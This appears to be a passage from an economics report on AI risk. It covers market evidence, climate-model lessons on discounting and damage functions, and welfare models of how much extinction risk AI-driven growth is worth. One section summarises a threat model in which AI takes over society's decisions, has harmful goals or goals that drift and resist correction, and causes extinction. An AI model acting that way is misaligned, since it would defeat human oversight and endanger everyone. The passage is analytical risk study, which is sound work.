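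Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in a 2026 post, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth makes US government debt safer because tax revenue rises with productivity, while most spending hardly responds over a decade. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points, although the post elsewhere gives the fall as 1.01 points. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if the debt had become safer.

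*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely. If so, yields reflect who benefits from AI as well as how fast the economy grows, which makes them harder to use as a growth forecast.

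Yields have also risen for reasons unrelated to new models. In September 2026, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* reported that long-term US yields were at their highest in years. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, this could reflect faster expected growth, but there are more ordinary explanations. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed the rise earlier in the year partly to heavy borrowing by AI companies, while PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* attributed it mainly to changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. These yields are also not adjusted for inflation, whereas the theory is about real rates.

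### Why AI shares can be expensive

Investors might pay high prices for AI companies' shares because they fear AI, as Chen (2026) shows in *Hedging the Singularity*, so high prices are not clear evidence that investors expect rapid growth. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest. Chen warns in the preface that one of the paper's three propositions, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The result about share prices does not depend on that proposition.

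In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25 percent (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Most of the gains go to founders and early investors, whose stakes ordinary investors cannot buy. Publicly traded AI stocks are the best protection available, because their dividends more than triple in a singularity, while those of other stocks rise by 20 percent.

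Chen sets γ at 4, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. Investors therefore pay more for shares that do well when households suffer such losses. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. A 1 percent chance of a 50 percent jump adds only half a percentage point to expected yearly growth (calculated for this report). An analyst who explained the price gap by growth alone would infer a much larger increase in expected growth.

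Chen's numbers illustrate how such a premium could arise, but they do not measure its actual size. Chen compares them with the Nasdaq, which has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that difference comes from higher profits. Andrews and Farboodi's data offer little support for the mechanism so far. If good news about AI made a singularity seem more likely, AI shares should have risen around those releases, but shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates.

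Adding extinction lowers the premium on AI shares, because shares can't protect investors who die. But investors' estimate of extinction risk can't be inferred from the premium alone, because different risks can produce the same premium. In Chen's table, AI shares are about 1.7 times as expensive as other shares, relative to dividends, if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.8 percent and no singularity causes extinction. The ratio is about the same if the yearly chance is 1 percent and a fifth of singularities kill everyone. The extinction risk is zero in the first case and about 8 percent over 40 years in the second (calculated for this report).

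## Climate economics: what damage functions and discount rates did to policy advice

Forecasts and market prices provide little information about extinction risk, so anyone setting a safety budget still needs a model that connects the economy to that risk. Climate economists have built models of this kind for climate change since the early 1990s, and governments have used them to decide how much it is worth spending to limit a global risk. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. Ye and colleagues added AI to DICE.

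### From growth to a price for carbon

The current version appears in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024). Output depends on labour, capital and a productivity trend that the modellers choose. Multiplying output by emissions per dollar gives total emissions, and policy can remove part of them. The rest raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and then the temperature. A damage function turns warming into lost output:

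share of output lost ≈ 0.0035 × T²,

where T is warming in °C since 1765. The loss is 3.1 percent at 3°C and 7 percent at 4.5°C. Cutting emissions costs output too. Eliminating them would have taken 11 percent of output in 2020, and would take 2.7 percent in 2100. The model's planner looks for the path of cuts that gives people the highest discounted well-being.

The result governments use most is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. DICE estimates it at $66 for 2020 under current policies, while the average carbon price worldwide was about $6. On the planner's best path, warming reaches 2.6°C in 2100 instead of 3.6°C, and the world gains $120 trillion, slightly less than one year's output.

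DICE is old enough to have a track record. An earlier draft, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), compares the 1992 version with the latest one. For 2015, the old version projected 1.17°C of warming and world output of $42 trillion, while the new one gives 1.15°C and $118 trillion. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of their output projections "a complete disaster", although much of the gap comes from a change in how they convert currencies. The temperature projection stayed close to the new figure because errors in output and in emissions per dollar can offset each other. The old version's emissions for 2015 were only 16 percent higher than the new one's.

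The policy advice changed more than the projected warming did. Rerunning the 1992 version of the DICE model gives a social cost of carbon of $18, compared with $61 in the 2023 draft. Barrage and Nordhaus attribute the increase to new views about damage, discount rates and output.

### Why Nordhaus and Stern disagreed

The best-known dispute in the field began in 2006 with the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. Stern called for immediate and drastic cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured modest cuts that would become stricter over the decades. Much of the difference came from the Ramsey rule, which sets the rate for discounting future consumption:

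discount rate = ρ + γg.

This is the interest-rate formula from the bond-market research without the extinction term. Here g is again the growth of consumption per person.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, compares Stern's and Nordhaus's choices of ρ and γ. Stern argued that ignoring a person's welfare because of their birth date is unethical, so he set ρ close to zero. He set γ at 1. Nordhaus chose a ρ of 1.5 percent and a γ of 2 to match market returns, which gives a discount rate of about 5.5 percent when growth is 2 percent. Stern's rate was 1.4 percent, according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). $1 million of damage a century from now is worth $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's (calculated for this report).

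Pindyck puts the social cost of carbon at $20 or less under Nordhaus's assumptions and above $200 under Stern's, although the Stern Review's own figure was about $85. The table shows how strongly the discount rate affects results in the current version of DICE. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon in 2020 | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
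|---|---|---|
| 1% | $485 | $370 |
| 2% | $176 | $138 |
| 3% | $87 | $52 |
| 4% | $49 | $20 |
| 5% | $32 | $8 |

The dispute went beyond discounting, as Pindyck also considers Stern's assumptions about warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions to be outside the usual range. But separate models now give similar answers when they use the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses a newer model, GIVE, to estimate a social cost of $185 at a rate of 2 percent, close to the $176 from DICE. The 5-to-95 percent range around the GIVE estimate is $44 to $413, so the similar central estimates still leave the social cost very uncertain.

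Economists have not settled which rate is right. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but argued that economists know much less about the correct rate than they usually admit. Pindyck regards ρ as a choice for policymakers, because economics cannot show how much one generation should care about another.

Using market returns does not avoid the problem, because safe and risky investments earn different returns. DICE now starts from a safe return of 2 percent and a premium of 5 percent for economy-wide risk. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that climate investments carry half of that risk, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence for this. The assumption gives a near-term rate of 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5 percent. If climate investments carried none of the risk, the rate would be about 2 percent, and the social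 cost of carbon at that rate is $176.

### What supports the damage function

Pindyck criticises the damage function most harshly. He argues that economists have no theory of how output falls as temperature rises, whereas climate scientists at least have physics to limit their estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon can cause. He writes that modellers choose a convenient curve and set its numbers to match common opinion about 2 to 4°C of warming. Some of the support for these numbers is circular. Nordhaus once justified his by citing a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which put losses at 1 to 5 percent of GDP for 4°C, but the panel had taken that range from a survey of models like his.

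The current function rests on more research, but part of it is still judgement. Of the 3.1 percent loss at 3°C, 1.6 points come from a review of published estimates and 1 point from a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Barrage and Nordhaus add the remaining 0.5 points for harms that researchers have not yet quantified reliably. Another team's review supports a loss of about 9 percent at the same temperature. Using that figure raises the social cost of carbon on the best path from $50 to $124.

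Even with perfect data on mild warming, the shape of the damage curve would remain uncertain. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming in one function and with the fourth power in another, and both give a 3.1 percent loss at 3°C. At 2°C the first gives 1.4 percent and the second 0.6 percent, a difference that would be hard to detect in national accounts. At 6°C the first gives 12 percent and the second 50 percent (calculated for this report). Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their function is unsuitable above about 4°C.

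Warming might reduce the growth of output as well as its level. A 3 percent loss in the level of output stays at 3 percent if the temperature stops rising. If warming instead took 0.1 percentage points off growth every year, output would be almost 10 percent lower after a century and the gap would keep widening (also calculated here). Pindyck cites studies of more than 130 countries in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates, but DICE applies its damage to the level of output.

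Pindyck concludes that such models are "close to useless" for policy and give a false impression of precision. He still supports a carbon tax as insurance, and suggests starting with a rough figure and revising it as knowledge improves. For catastrophes, he would ask experts for plausible probabilities and sizes of loss, as analysts of nuclear war did during the Cold War, then calculate how much it would be worth paying to reduce them.

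Some modellers respond to uncertainty by giving each parameter a range and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck (2017) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this gains nothing when nobody knows the underlying relationships. The same objection applies to Jones's simulations.

Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models by arguing that a model need not copy the world to answer a particular question. DICE, for example, shows clearly how the discount rate changes the trade-off between consumption now and later. This is a good reason to use the model to compare assumptions, but it does not make the damage estimates at high temperatures more reliable. Pindyck's alternative would also need guesses about catastrophic losses, though readers could see them more easily.

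### When rare disasters dominate the calculation

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought standard models underestimated the danger for a different reason. He argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) that rare disasters could matter more than the discount rate.

Feedbacks are one reason why extreme warming is hard to rule out. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming causes further changes, such as less reflective ice, that add to it. If these feedbacks have a combined strength of f, the total is

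warming = 1.2/(1 − f).

The total is 3°C when f is 0.6, 6°C when f is 0.8, and 12°C when f is 0.9. A modest increase in f therefore raises the total by much more than an equal decrease lowers it. Jones and Tonetti's formula for long-run growth has the same denominator, with Φ in place of f, so it is just as sensitive when Φ is close to 1.

Weitzman's very rough guess was that doubling carbon dioxide had a 5 percent chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of causing more than 20°C. He then proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be used. This result is now known as the dismal theorem.

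For example, if γ is 3, each halving of people's consumption makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable to them. If each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much to the expected value of a dollar as the previous one did, and the total grows without limit. If each is a sixteenth as likely, it adds half as much, and the total is finite. Probabilities that fall too slowly for the total to be finite form a "fat tail". Weitzman showed that fat tails arise naturally when people estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, because they can never rule out a much wider spread.

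Weitzman made the loss finite by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life, so he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. How much it should spend then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can observe.

In his reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but disputed the assumptions. He argued that if zero consumption were infinitely bad, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, and no society behaves that way. He also thought Weitzman's probabilities of extreme warming were too high, because Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies instead of combining their evidence. Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more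 than about 12°C of warming.

Nordhaus then studied how often economies collapsed in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In the full sample of disasters, the chance of a given collapse was inversely proportional to its size raised to the power of about 4.2. For the very worst disasters, the exponent was about 2.4, indicating a fatter tail. He concluded that if the exponent were 3, the loss would be infinite only if γ were at least 4.

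The draft seems to set that threshold too high by one. By the halving argument, the total becomes infinite once γ reaches the exponent itself, so the threshold would be 3, or about 2.4 for the worst collapses (this report's calculation). Economists often use values of γ in that range, so the data are less reassuring than Nordhaus suggested. However, national collapses are a weak guide to global ones, and the total still stays finite if survival is given a finite value.

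Nordhaus's most useful point for safety spending is that the theorem does not account for what policy can achieve. If the distribution of asteroid sizes has a fat tail but nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, the expected loss is enormous, yet those asteroids should not affect how much society spends on deflection. That spending should depend on how much of the loss it would prevent. Nordhaus found no convincing case that climate change meets the theorem's conditions, but he listed other possible disasters that deserve attention, including "robotic enslavement".

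### Discounting money and discounting lives

The Ramsey rule appears to make future catastrophes unimportant if AI makes the economy grow quickly. Take ρ at 1 percent and γ at 2. With growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent, and a dollar received in 30 years is worth 22 cents today. With growth of 10 percent, the rate is 21 percent and the same dollar is worth 0.2 cents. (All figures here were calculated for this report, with continuous compounding.)

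The future dollar is worth so little because the people who receive it will be rich. Their lives do not lose value for that reason. The money value of a year of life is the well-being it provides, divided by the well-being that one more dollar provides:

value of a life-year = u(c)/u′(c),

where u(c) is well-being from consumption c, measured so that being dead counts as zero, and u′(c) is the gain from a little more consumption. As consumption grows, u′(c) falls at a rate of γg. With γ above 1, u(c) has a ceiling and changes little once people are well off. The money value of a life-year therefore rises at close to γg. Discounting it at ρ + γg cancels that rise and leaves a rate of about ρ.

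Suppose a year of life is now worth five times a person's yearly consumption. The table gives its value 30 years from now in multiples of today's yearly consumption.

| Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 30 years | Value of a life-year in 30 years | The same life-year, discounted to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 22 cents | 18 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.2 cents | 2,400 | 4.4 |

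Faster growth makes a future dollar worth about 120 times less, but it makes a future life-year worth 9 percent more. An analyst who discounted at 21 percent but kept the value of a statistical life fixed at $10 million would value a life saved 30 years from now at only $18,000. This would be a mistake, because growth also raises the amount people would pay to stay alive.

The same reasoning narrows the gap between Nordhaus and Stern. For money a century away, their discount rates give present values that differ by a factor of more than 50. For lives, only ρ matters much. A life-year a century away counts for 22 percent of a present one if ρ is 1.5 percent and counts fully if ρ is zero, so the two values differ by a factor of about 4.5.

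The result depends on using one utility function for both money and lives. In the fast-growth case, this implies that people 30 years from now would value a year of life at about 120 times their yearly consumption, compared with five times today, which some readers will doubt. If the value of life rose only in proportion to income, the discount rate for life-years would be ρ + (γ − 1)g, or 11 percent, and a life-year 30 years from now would be worth less than 4 percent of a present one. But anyone who assumes this has to explain why rich people care so little about another dollar yet would not give up a larger share of their income to live longer.

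### What carries over to AI

Climate economics gives some support to the idea that rough models can justify the direction of a policy change without justifying its exact size. Every discount rate in the DICE table gives a social cost of carbon above $30, at least five times the average carbon price. Jones's case for a larger safety budget similarly supports an increase without establishing the exact amount.

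The climate case is stronger because engineers know how to prevent emissions and roughly what it costs. Barrage and Nordhaus use detailed energy models to estimate that removing the last ton of emissions in 2050 would cost about $515. Every ton avoided reduces warming a little, whereas a dollar spent on AI safety may reduce the risk substantially or not at all.

Climate researchers can also correct their models as new evidence arrives. They have measured more than 1°C of warming and some of its effects on crops, deaths and growth, and governments can revise a carbon tax in response. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would have no precedent and would leave no one to adjust the policy afterwards. A hazard function that ties extinction risk to AI capability or to growth therefore has even less data behind it than the damage function Pindyck criticised. Smaller AI accidents could provide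 some evidence, but estimating the chance of extinction from them would be like predicting the effects of 10°C of warming from those of 1°C.

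## Welfare models: how much extinction risk growth is worth

A few economists have used growth models to calculate the highest extinction risk that a planner who cares about human well-being would accept for the growth that comes with it. They don't claim to know the actual risk, but readers can compare this cutoff with their own estimates. Published cutoffs range from 0.001 percent to more than 90 percent, mostly because of different assumptions about the value of life. Growth forecasts account for very little of the range.

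### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the draft of a paper published in 2024, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate g but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume a constant amount forever.

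Another year of AI gives people g more consumption, in proportion to what they have. It also costs them a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The planner should keep the AI running as long as δ × v is less than g, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

Jones estimates the current value of v from the $10 million value of a statistical life. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

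As in the climate calculations, that value, v, rises as people get richer. If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year, the planner stops when v reaches 10. Under log utility (γ = 1), v rises by only 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from today's 6 to 10. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so v reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57 percent.

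| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. At 10 percent growth, the planner turns the AI on only if the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent.

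Faster growth moves that line but may hardly change the total risk the planner accepts. Suppose growth is 30 percent and the yearly risk is still 1 percent. Under log utility, the planner would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner would stop after five years and accept a 4.8 percent chance, compared with 4.4 percent under slower growth (calculated for this report). Consumption would have risen more than fourfold by then, so people would gain little from another year of growth.

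The model also predicts that poorer people will accept more risk from AI than richer people. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and would accept less than 0.8 percent (also calculated here).

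### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model is more realistic about time. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Adopting AI brings an immediate, one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, growth rises to 10 percent in one scenario, and consumption immediately becomes infinite in the other. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth taking.

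| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, a planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1 percent in exchange for infinite wealth. Present well-being is 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. With ordinary growth, the discounted average of people's well-being is already 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent would raise the average to 6.83, for which the maximum acceptable risk is 4.9 percent.

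The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate adds a third to the discounted number of years people live, and each of those years is worth nearly 7. Jones describes lower mortality as being in the same units as extinction risk, since both change the number of years lived. A planner with γ at 2 or 3 should therefore care much more about whether AI cures diseases than about how fast it makes the economy grow. None of the large growth simulations described earlier projects mortality.

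Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the discount rate so that distant generations count for much more. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI does lengthen lives, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. Part of this rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow permanently faster once fewer people die. In another example, where the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

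These cutoffs assume a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. With γ at 2, longer lives and a 10 percent risk, waiting a year is worthwhile in the model if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point (calculated for this report), because AI would have saved about half a percent of the population during that year. So even if the risk is below a cutoff of 29 percent, it may be better to delay using AI.

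Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner point out that parents can partly offset their own mortality by having children who outlive them, whereas extinction would kill the children too. People who care about their descendants therefore have a reason to accept less extinction risk than the second model allows.

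### Extinction at once, later or by degrees

Growiec and Prettner extend the analysis to dangers that appear only after AI has seemed safe for years. They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain steps. Transformative AI arrives (probability p₁), it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), and its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃). If its goals are good at first, they may still go wrong later and resist correction (p₄). The total probability of doom is

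p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives a total of 19 percent. Other combinations give nearly the same total but very different prospects for growth, because only a takeover leads to explosive growth in Growiec and Prettner's framework. They know of no expert estimates of the separate probabilities, and the values they use are illustrative.

An AI that ignores human needs could kill everyone immediately. Extinction could come later if the AI began making something lethal once it was rich enough, or if it stopped working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it. Danger could also grow gradually as economic growth damages the environment or deprives people of purpose.

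The main calculation compares a future without a takeover, where consumption grows 1.75 percent a year and nobody dies from AI, to one with a takeover, where growth is much faster but extinction is possible. The earlier figures of 45 percent for γ = 1 and 0.28 percent for γ = 1.5 are the largest immediate extinction risks the planner accepts at 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. For γ = 2, the limit is 0.001 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, a planner with γ = 1.5 requires at least 196 years before it happens.

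A more patient planner, with a lower discount rate, is less willing to accept a delayed catastrophe. Events after the first century get 5 percent of the total weight at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 82 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. Under log utility and with 30 percent growth, a planner with a 5 percent discount rate would give up 27 percent of consumption every year to prevent certain extinction in a hundred years, while one with a 3 percent rate would give up 92 percent.

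An immediate catastrophe destroys the whole future at any discount rate, so patience affects the tolerated risk only by changing how much the planner values AI's improvement to that future. Under log utility, the advantage of fast growth keeps increasing, and a patient planner counts more of it. The tolerated risk therefore rises from 34 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 88 percent at 0.2 percent. When γ is above 1, patience usually lowers the tolerated risk, because people would approach the ceiling on well-being without AI too, only more slowly, and a patient planner gives that delay less weight. With γ at 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent cuts the tolerated risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent (calculated for this report).

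For gradual danger, Growiec and Prettner need a hazard function. They begin with one from earlier work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell:

yearly hazard = m̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is consumption, H is the amount of safety measures, and m̄, ε and β are constants. A planner who sees the danger can build up H as the economy grows. An AI with fixed goals might not, so Growiec and Prettner remove H and try two milder functions. In one, the hazard equals ε times the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount each year when growth is steady. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects AI unless ε is practically zero.

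In the other, the hazard rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner tolerates a maximum of 1.7 percent a year under log utility and 0.009 percent with γ at 1.5. No observations so far favour either curve over the other, or over one in which the hazard depends on AI's capabilities and not directly on consumption.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that a planner with log utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This would set consumption back by only about seven years, because the economy grows 30 percent a year and consumption rises eightfold in that time.

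They then argue that even AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate, a probability of doom below 0.01 percent, would justify paying at least 10 percent of consumption. But that calculation starts at the moment of an AI takeover, with p₃ and p₄ both at 1 percent, so the risk is about 2 percent. To get LeCun's total, they also assume a 1 in 200 chance that AI arrives and takes over. At the same growth and discount rates, a planner would pay 25 percent of consumption when facing the 2 percent risk, but about 0.2 percent (calculated for this report) when facing a 0.01 percent risk.

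### A year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption

When γ is 2, the planner in Jones's model accepts an extinction risk of about 5 percent, while the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts 0.001 percent. The two models' growth and discount rates are too similar to explain a difference of several thousandfold. Most of it comes from the initial level of consumption that Growiec and Prettner assume.

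They set it at today's level without giving a number, but their results imply one. Under log utility, the tolerated immediate risk in their model is

(g_AI − g₀) / (ρ × ln C₀ + g_AI),

where g_AI and g₀ are growth with and without AI, and C₀ is starting consumption. With growth rates of 30 and 1.75 percent, ρ at 3 percent and their reported risk of 45.36 percent, C₀ comes to about 47,000. The same number reproduces their results for γ at 1.5 and 2 (all calculations in this subsection were made for this report).

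The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and well-being is zero at that minimum. The 47,000 looks like a person's yearly consumption in dollars, but if it is, subsistence costs one dollar a year.

The choice of unit makes a modest difference under log utility but an enormous one with a higher γ, because someone at 47,000 times subsistence has almost reached the ceiling on well-being. Another dollar then adds almost nothing to their well-being, so a year of life is worth a very large sum. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at Jones's figure for US consumption, compared with Jones's own value of $250,000.

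The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but gives a year of life Jones's value of six years of consumption.

| γ | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's results, in years of consumption | Their tolerated risk | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Curvature still changes the answer, but now by a factor of about 7 instead of 40,000. Much of the original sensitivity to γ came from letting the value of life change with it. Jones avoids this by adjusting a constant in the utility function so that a year of life is worth 6 today for every γ.

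The planner also becomes more willing to accept delayed extinction. With γ at 1.5, it would accept certain extinction after 63 years instead of 196. Growiec and Prettner report that their planner would accept at most a 1.2 percent chance that AI turns deadly after 50 years. With Jones's value of life, the limit rises to 68 percent. Few people would endorse that number, which reflects how little weight a 3 percent discount rate gives to anyone alive in 50 years.

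Jones's value is uncertain too, since it comes from small risks to individuals. With γ at 2, doubling the value from 6 to 12 cuts the tolerated immediate risk from 8 to 4 percent. Four percent is still within the range of serious estimates of the danger, so whether AI is worth the risk in the model can depend on whose estimate one uses. Growiec and Prettner mention leaders of AI companies who put the probability of doom at 10 to 25 percent. That range is above the tolerated risk with γ at 2, includes it with γ at 1.5, and is far below it under log utility.

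The table shows how the tolerated immediate risk depends on the growth forecast, for a fixed value of life and a discount rate of 3 percent.

| γ | 5 percent growth | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 59% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 9% |

When γ is 2, replacing a forecast of 5 percent growth with infinite wealth raises the cutoff from 4 to 9 percent. The disputes over bottlenecks and research loops are about where in this row the economy will end up, and doubling the value of a year of life changes the cutoff about as much as all of those disputes combined. The growth forecast determines the result only under log utility, where an optimistic enough forecast can justify almost any extinction risk.

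### When standing still is also dangerous

In all of these calculations, a world without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption. If existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, is already dangerous, stopping progress leaves people exposed to that danger indefinitely.

The analysis uses cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If cumulative risk is X, the probability of long-term survival is e^(−X). Long-term survival is possible only if X is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero.

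Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "state risk" for danger that depends on the state of technology and builds up for as long as people remain in that state. To use this report's own illustrative numbers, suppose that a dangerous stage of technology carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, takes 20 years to pass through, and leads to complete safety. The chance of extinction is 18 percent. Moving through the stage twice as fast lowers it to under 10 percent. A society that stopped halfway would keep facing the 1 percent annual risk and would almost certainly be extinct within a few centuries.

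Speed helps in this example only because safety lies ahead. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner in their December 2024 draft. The planner consumes a fraction x of potential output A and gives up the rest for safety, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1.

If x never changes, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But as people get richer, they lose less by giving up a dollar, and they have a better future to protect. The planner therefore lowers x. If γ is high enough, the hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

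The model supports fast growth only if society spends most of the proceeds on safety, as a numerical example shows. With α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 2, the hazard falls in the long run at a third of the growth rate of A, and the share of output that people consume falls at two thirds of it. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, the total risk from then on is about 14 percent if A grows 2 percent a year and about 1 percent if it grows 30 percent. Even in the slow case, safety takes about three quarters of potential output after a century (calculated for this report from the draft's equations).

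Other dangers come from developing a technology, like the danger Gan attaches to each step up in capability. The hazard rate for this transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, the pace doesn't affect the total risk, as in Gan's model. If ζ is 2, running the same experiments in five years instead of ten doubles the total risk, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

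The two kinds of danger together imply a safest speed. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that ζ is 2 and that, at the present pace, the next stage of technology adds 0.10 to cumulative risk through the time spent in it and 0.025 through the experiments. Doubling the pace makes each contribution 0.05, so the total falls from 0.125 to 0.10, the minimum. If the experiments instead contribute 0.10 and the time spent 0.025, halving the pace is safest. More generally, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to passages of the December 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high". How high depends on the relative size of the two risks, which nobody has measured for AI.

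Jones's model can also include state risk, where removing another cause of extinction has the same effect as lowering the death rate. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Growiec and Prettner cite, puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at one in six, with AI responsible for about 10 percentage points. The other causes amount to a little under 0.1 percent a year. If AI removed a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, Jones's cutoff for 10 percent growth with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 percent (calculated for this report). Growiec and Prettner doubt the gain would be so large. They think the background hazard is far smaller than the danger from AI, and note that AI could also increase the background hazard by helping people design pathogens.

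### Objections to speeding up

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that people who want to minimise total risk should prefer faster AI development if they believe three things: that AI speeds up technology across the board; that the danger comes mainly from the state of technology, or rises not much more than in proportion to the speed of progress; and that policymakers make the best trade-off between consumption and safety. They add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI research. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, drew a much broader conclusion from the 2024 draft, taking it as support for the view that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

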